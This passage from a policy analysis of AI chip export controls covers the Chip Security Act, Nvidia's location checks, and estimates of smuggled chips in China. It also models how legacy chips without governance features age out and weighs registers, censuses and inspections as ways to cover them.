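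Congress was still negotiating in early December 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) described the bill in mid-November as one of three on chip security that might go into the Senate's defense authorization act. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the final package, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's support improves the bill's chances, but whether it covers any chips already abroad will depend on the final wording.

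### Is it feasible, and is it a back door?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

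Foster's account is secondhand, but it fits what Nvidia has done. The company had demonstrated a location check by December 2025, and less than three weeks after Foster's interview it announced that it would require one from a class of customers. For recent chips with willing owners, it is now hard to defend calling location checks "infeasible", and fairer to call them "untested". Nvidia hasn't published any results on how well its tool determines location or how it performs when an owner tries to cheat.

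Supporters of the bill go further and claim that the government could find out where chips are after they have left the country. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group, argues that the required measures would detect and prevent smuggling. Detection is plausible for new chips with complete sales records, but the technology doesn't support the claim for chips already shipped. A legal power to verify a chip's location doesn't give Commerce a way to get a reply from the chip, so Commerce would have to rely on the owner's cooperation or on inspectors.

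Some critics fear that the mechanism itself would be a security weakness. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that sensitive American government, military and business systems use the same chips, so an attacker who found a flaw could obtain their location data or even disable them. A read-only agent that the owner can inspect and remove carries less risk of chips being disabled than firmware able to stop a chip, but it still gathers information about a data center in one place, which an attacker might want.

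In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. Nvidia said in August that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and argued that such features would give hackers a way in (reported in Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

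Fleet Intelligence is consistent with that denial, since it is visible, open-source software that can't shut down a chip. But Nvidia stressed in 2025 that the service was optional, and it will soon be mandatory for foreign neoclouds. A buyer who already suspected Nvidia of working for the US government may take the change as confirmation and become warier of all its updates, including firmware updates unrelated to export controls.

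## Whether the old chips will age out

The alternative to updating old chips is to wait. The world's computing capacity is growing so fast that chips without governance features could soon be a small share of the total, whatever their owners do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on restricting access to AI models, argues that governance "must govern the margin of new compute entering the ecosystem" and need not cover the older chips, because their importance will shrink. It concedes that those chips will keep running for a "substantial transition period".

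Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, attributes to "Secure, Governable Chips" an estimate that sufficiently widespread deployment would take another four years after the 18 months to four years of development. CNAS's own summary of the report gives only the development time, and Ansari doesn't include the reasoning behind the four years, so it is best treated as a rough figure. The essay *can hardware save us from software* gives a similar guess of three to five years to replace the computing capacity of the major data centers. It calls waiting for old chips to become uncompetitive the cheapest option, but a very slow one unless governments combine it with retrofits or replacement.

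### How fast the old share shrinks

Suppose that from a certain date every new AI chip in the world has the features, and no earlier chip does. If a fraction *s* of the old chips survives each year, and total capacity multiplies by *g* each year, then:

old share after *t* years = (*s* ÷ *g*)^*t*

The table shows the result if 90 percent of old chips survive each year.

| Yearly growth in total capacity | Old share after two years | Old share after four years |
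|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9% | 0.8% |
| 2.5× | 13% | 1.7% |
| 2× | 20% | 4.1% |
| 1.5× | 36% | 13% |

Recent growth has been near the top of this range. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, found in October 2026 that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. That figure describes sales, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate. Direct estimates of the stock's growth are similar. Epoch AI calculated that the world's stock tripled in 2025, and its *AI chips* page gave 2.6-fold growth over a year in a November 2026 update. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

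The survival rate matters much less. If no old chip ever failed, the old share after four years of 2.5-fold annual growth would be 2.6 percent instead of 1.7. Epoch AI estimates that a typical Nvidia data center chip probably lasts three to six years. If chips lasted three years on average and retired at a constant rate, about 72 percent would survive each year, and the old share would be 0.7 percent. Under any of these assumptions, old chips would be a small part of the world total after four years, provided that growth continues.

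The old chips would not be gone, however. When total computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, about 60 percent of it is less than a year old, so most of the legacy stock would be nearly new when the requirement began. If every chip lasted exactly six years, that 60 percent would still be working five years later.

Shortages also give owners a reason to keep old chips. CNAS (2026) reported in May that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more than it had several years earlier because demand had grown faster than efficiency. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) includes a scenario in which expensive hardware keeps old fleets in service longer. A shortage severe enough to slow the growth of new capacity would do more to preserve old chips' share of total capacity than their longer service life would.

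The share also depends on whose capacity is counted, which is a bigger problem for the argument. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smuggled chips made up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, but roughly a third of China's. An American rule can't put governance features into chips that Chinese companies design and make. As the smuggled H100s wear out, Chinese buyers may replace them with domestic chips that also lack these features, so the ungoverned share of China's capacity might not fall at all.

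### What delay does

The model's timeline starts only when new chips have the features. Each year of delay multiplies the legacy stock by *g*, because almost all chips sold that year add to it. O'Gara and colleagues warned in 2025 that this stock was growing as manufacturers met rising demand, and they favored mechanisms that don't require major changes to chip design.

Epoch AI's estimates imply a world stock of around 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a requirement that began at the end of 2026 would leave about 55 million H100-equivalents uncovered, and one that began at the end of 2027 would leave almost 140 million. With a later start, the old chips' share of the total would fall at the same pace from a later date, but the stock of old chips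 would be permanently larger.

This makes delay in developing secure hardware more harmful than it looks. If chips kept shipping without the features during development, the legacy stock would grow about fourfold in 18 months and almost fortyfold in four years. Even the Chip Security Act's one-year deadline, which concerns much simpler mechanisms, would allow it to grow about 2.5-fold. Ansari adds that a requirement is practical only while a few firms and countries control advanced chipmaking, and argues that this window is narrowing on about the same timescale as the development work.

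### What the surviving chips can do

Developing a model with a particular dangerous capability takes less hardware over time, because chips and algorithms both improve. Someone who has only old chips can still often benefit from the better algorithms. This is the main counterargument to the idea that old chips will age out. It comes from CNAS's December 2024 working paper, in which Fist, Burga and Chilukuri used it to explain why export controls keep expanding.

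If algorithms improve so that a given amount of computation achieves *a* times as much each year, what the surviving old chips can do changes like this:

capability of the old stock after *t* years = (*s* × *a*)^*t*

With *s* at 0.9 and *a* at 3, the old stock could do about 53 times as much after four years, even though about a third of the chips would have failed. The value of 3 is only an illustration, but at 90 percent survival, any improvement above about 11 percent a year more than makes up for the failures.

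Epoch AI has measured a much faster trend. The cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. The figures aren't values for *a*, because part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware and because they cover running models, not training them. They are still relevant to anyone who wants to misuse an existing model and needs chips only to run it.

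Suppose that training a model that could help design a biological weapon takes 100,000 H100s for three months today. If training efficiency triples each year, the same three-month run would need about 1,235 H100s four years from now. The smuggler in the Malaysian case moved 2,400 chips. If a tenth of them failed every year, about 1,570 would still work after four years, enough for a project that would have needed one of the world's larger data centers when the chips were new. Some improvements rely on features that only newer chips have, so old chips would gain less, but the gain would have to be much smaller to change the conclusion.

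Frontier training is different because the computation it requires keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. Epoch AI's central estimate for the smuggled stock is 660,000 H100s. If each delivered 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they could complete the Grok 4 run in about 22 days. They would have to be in one well-connected cluster, which they almost certainly are not. After four more years of fivefold annual growth, a frontier run would be 625 times as large, and the same chips would need more than 37 years.

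American export controls are meant both to keep a rival from training frontier models and to keep fixed capabilities out of dangerous hands. Waiting for old chips to age out works for the first aim, which depends on their share of total computing power, but not for the second, which depends on how much they can do in absolute terms.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, argue that governing the moving frontier will probably be enough. The same advances that make old capabilities cheap also help the actors with the most computing power, who should stay ahead and can use their better models to build defenses. An AI that finds software flaws is less dangerous once defenders have used a stronger one to fix them. This seems plausible for software, where a patch can spread in days. It is less reliable for biological weapons, because vaccines and protective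 equipment take far longer to make and distribute, and could arrive after the capability has already become cheap. Aarne and Petrie also don't rule out that quite small amounts of computing could become a serious threat.

### How many chips are already out of view

In a 2023 analysis, CNAS judged the smuggling trade to be fairly small but likely to grow, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate for physical chips is lower, about 466,000, because many of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the more powerful Blackwell generation.

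Epoch AI estimated the total from both supply and demand. For the supply estimate, it collected allegations from indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted them for false claims and undetected smuggling. It assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of diverted computing power had been detected, with a median of 25 percent, a guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave about 530,000. For the demand estimate, it multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by their sales, as Grunewald and Fist had done, and got about 700,000.

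The agreement between the two estimates is somewhat reassuring, but both are fragile. Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of the alleged diversions. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company, though the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's range for that case starts at zero. The demand-side figure takes its main inputs from Grunewald and Fist, as does a separate estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, so these estimates don't independently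 confirm one another.

Epoch AI did not project the total into 2026. The US government had loosened its controls on paper, which reduces the incentive to smuggle, and the authorities had disrupted several large operations. Even if smuggling had stopped at the end of 2025, most of the smuggled chips would be new enough to last for years.

Legal exports are a separate addition to the legacy stock in China. China bought almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20, or around 220,000 H100-equivalents, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the April 2025 licensing requirement. The H200s that BIS has been willing to license since January 2026 are legal too. Epoch AI also leaves out chips in other countries that Chinese customers rent through the cloud, because US rules generally allow this.

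### Records and inspections

Governments can regulate old chips without relying on hardware features. The simplest measure would be a rule, workable for chips of any age, that owners must notify BIS before transferring a large batch, for example more than 100 chips.

A threshold of 100 chips would cover almost all the volume in the cases Epoch AI lists. Only two of those cases involved fewer, one with 60 chips and the other with 6. But large schemes are also the most likely to attract investigators, and reporters found many Chinese vendors who sold only dozens of chips a month. A seller could also split 2,400 chips into 25 batches and report none of them. Smugglers would not file, so the notices would come from the lawful companies at the start of the chain. Those notices could still be useful. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the front company had no capacity to store or use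 the servers it was buying, which an official with advance notice of the sale could have checked.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a register that would list every high-performance AI chip's owner, location, declared purpose and transfers, whereas a notice records only one transfer. Outside auditors would check large data centers. Because registration would begin at manufacture, the register would miss chips already shipped unless someone also counted them.

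Aarne and Petrie propose such a count as part of international agreements on AI, under which new chips would carry a tamper-resistant "guarantee processor" that verifies or enforces agreed rules. They recognize that a country could get around such an agreement by gathering older chips into a large cluster and training a forbidden model on them. They therefore propose a census of existing chips, based on chipmakers' records and any government registers, followed by random inspections. Inspectors would check that the registered owner still has each chip and that it isn't part of a powerful undeclared cluster.

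They expect high coverage to be fairly easy because a small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips. Epoch AI later found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, so cooperation from these five companies could cover most of the stock. The other 29 percent would still be more than six million H100-equivalents, about ten times the central estimate for smuggled chips, and finding them would be much more work.

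Inspectors could look for missing chips by checking a small random sample of those on the register. Aarne and Petrie address a different problem, sabotage during manufacturing, and calculate that testing one finished chip in 1,000 would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. The formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the fraction tested and *n* is the size of the bad batch, and it also applies to missing chips. If 2,400 registered chips had left a Malaysian data center, a random check of one registered chip in 1,000 would have about a 91 percent chance of including at least one of them. But the sample can include only registered chips, so the check would miss any chip that disappeared before the census.

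Some of the registered chips could get better protection. Aarne and Petrie hope that owners would return some for retrofitting with the new hardware. According to *can hardware save us from software*, a startup called Tamper Sec is developing physical defenses that owners can add to existing servers, but parts added after manufacture are easier to attack than built-in ones. Another approach is to leave the chips unchanged and install special-purpose verification devices in data centers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, and it describes using these devices to regulate AI work in data centers. According to the report, this could be possible within a few years given a serious effort. The devices would cover both old and new chips, but only in data centers that inspectors know about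 and can enter.

For old chips that remain without such protection, Aarne and Petrie propose that the parties limit the size of clusters, and tighten the limit if the models they could train or run prove more dangerous than expected. This is the most direct way to deal with improving algorithms, but it would be demanding. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a limit meant to block one fixed capability would have to fall by two-thirds every year, and the parties would have to renegotiate it each time. Owners of lawful clusters would exceed the new limit even if they had bought no more chips.

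An international agreement could also cover chips that American export enforcement can't reach. Most holders of smuggled chips are in China, where selling them isn't a crime, so companies there could declare them to a Chinese census without admitting to an offense under Chinese law. But the Chinese government would have to want an accurate count. Aarne and Petrie warn that governments may be able to make companies falsify their records, and that nobody could prove that a country has no secret data centers. They expect intelligence agencies to look for these by checking satellite images for unexplained new buildings and watching for AI researchers who suddenly change their behavior.
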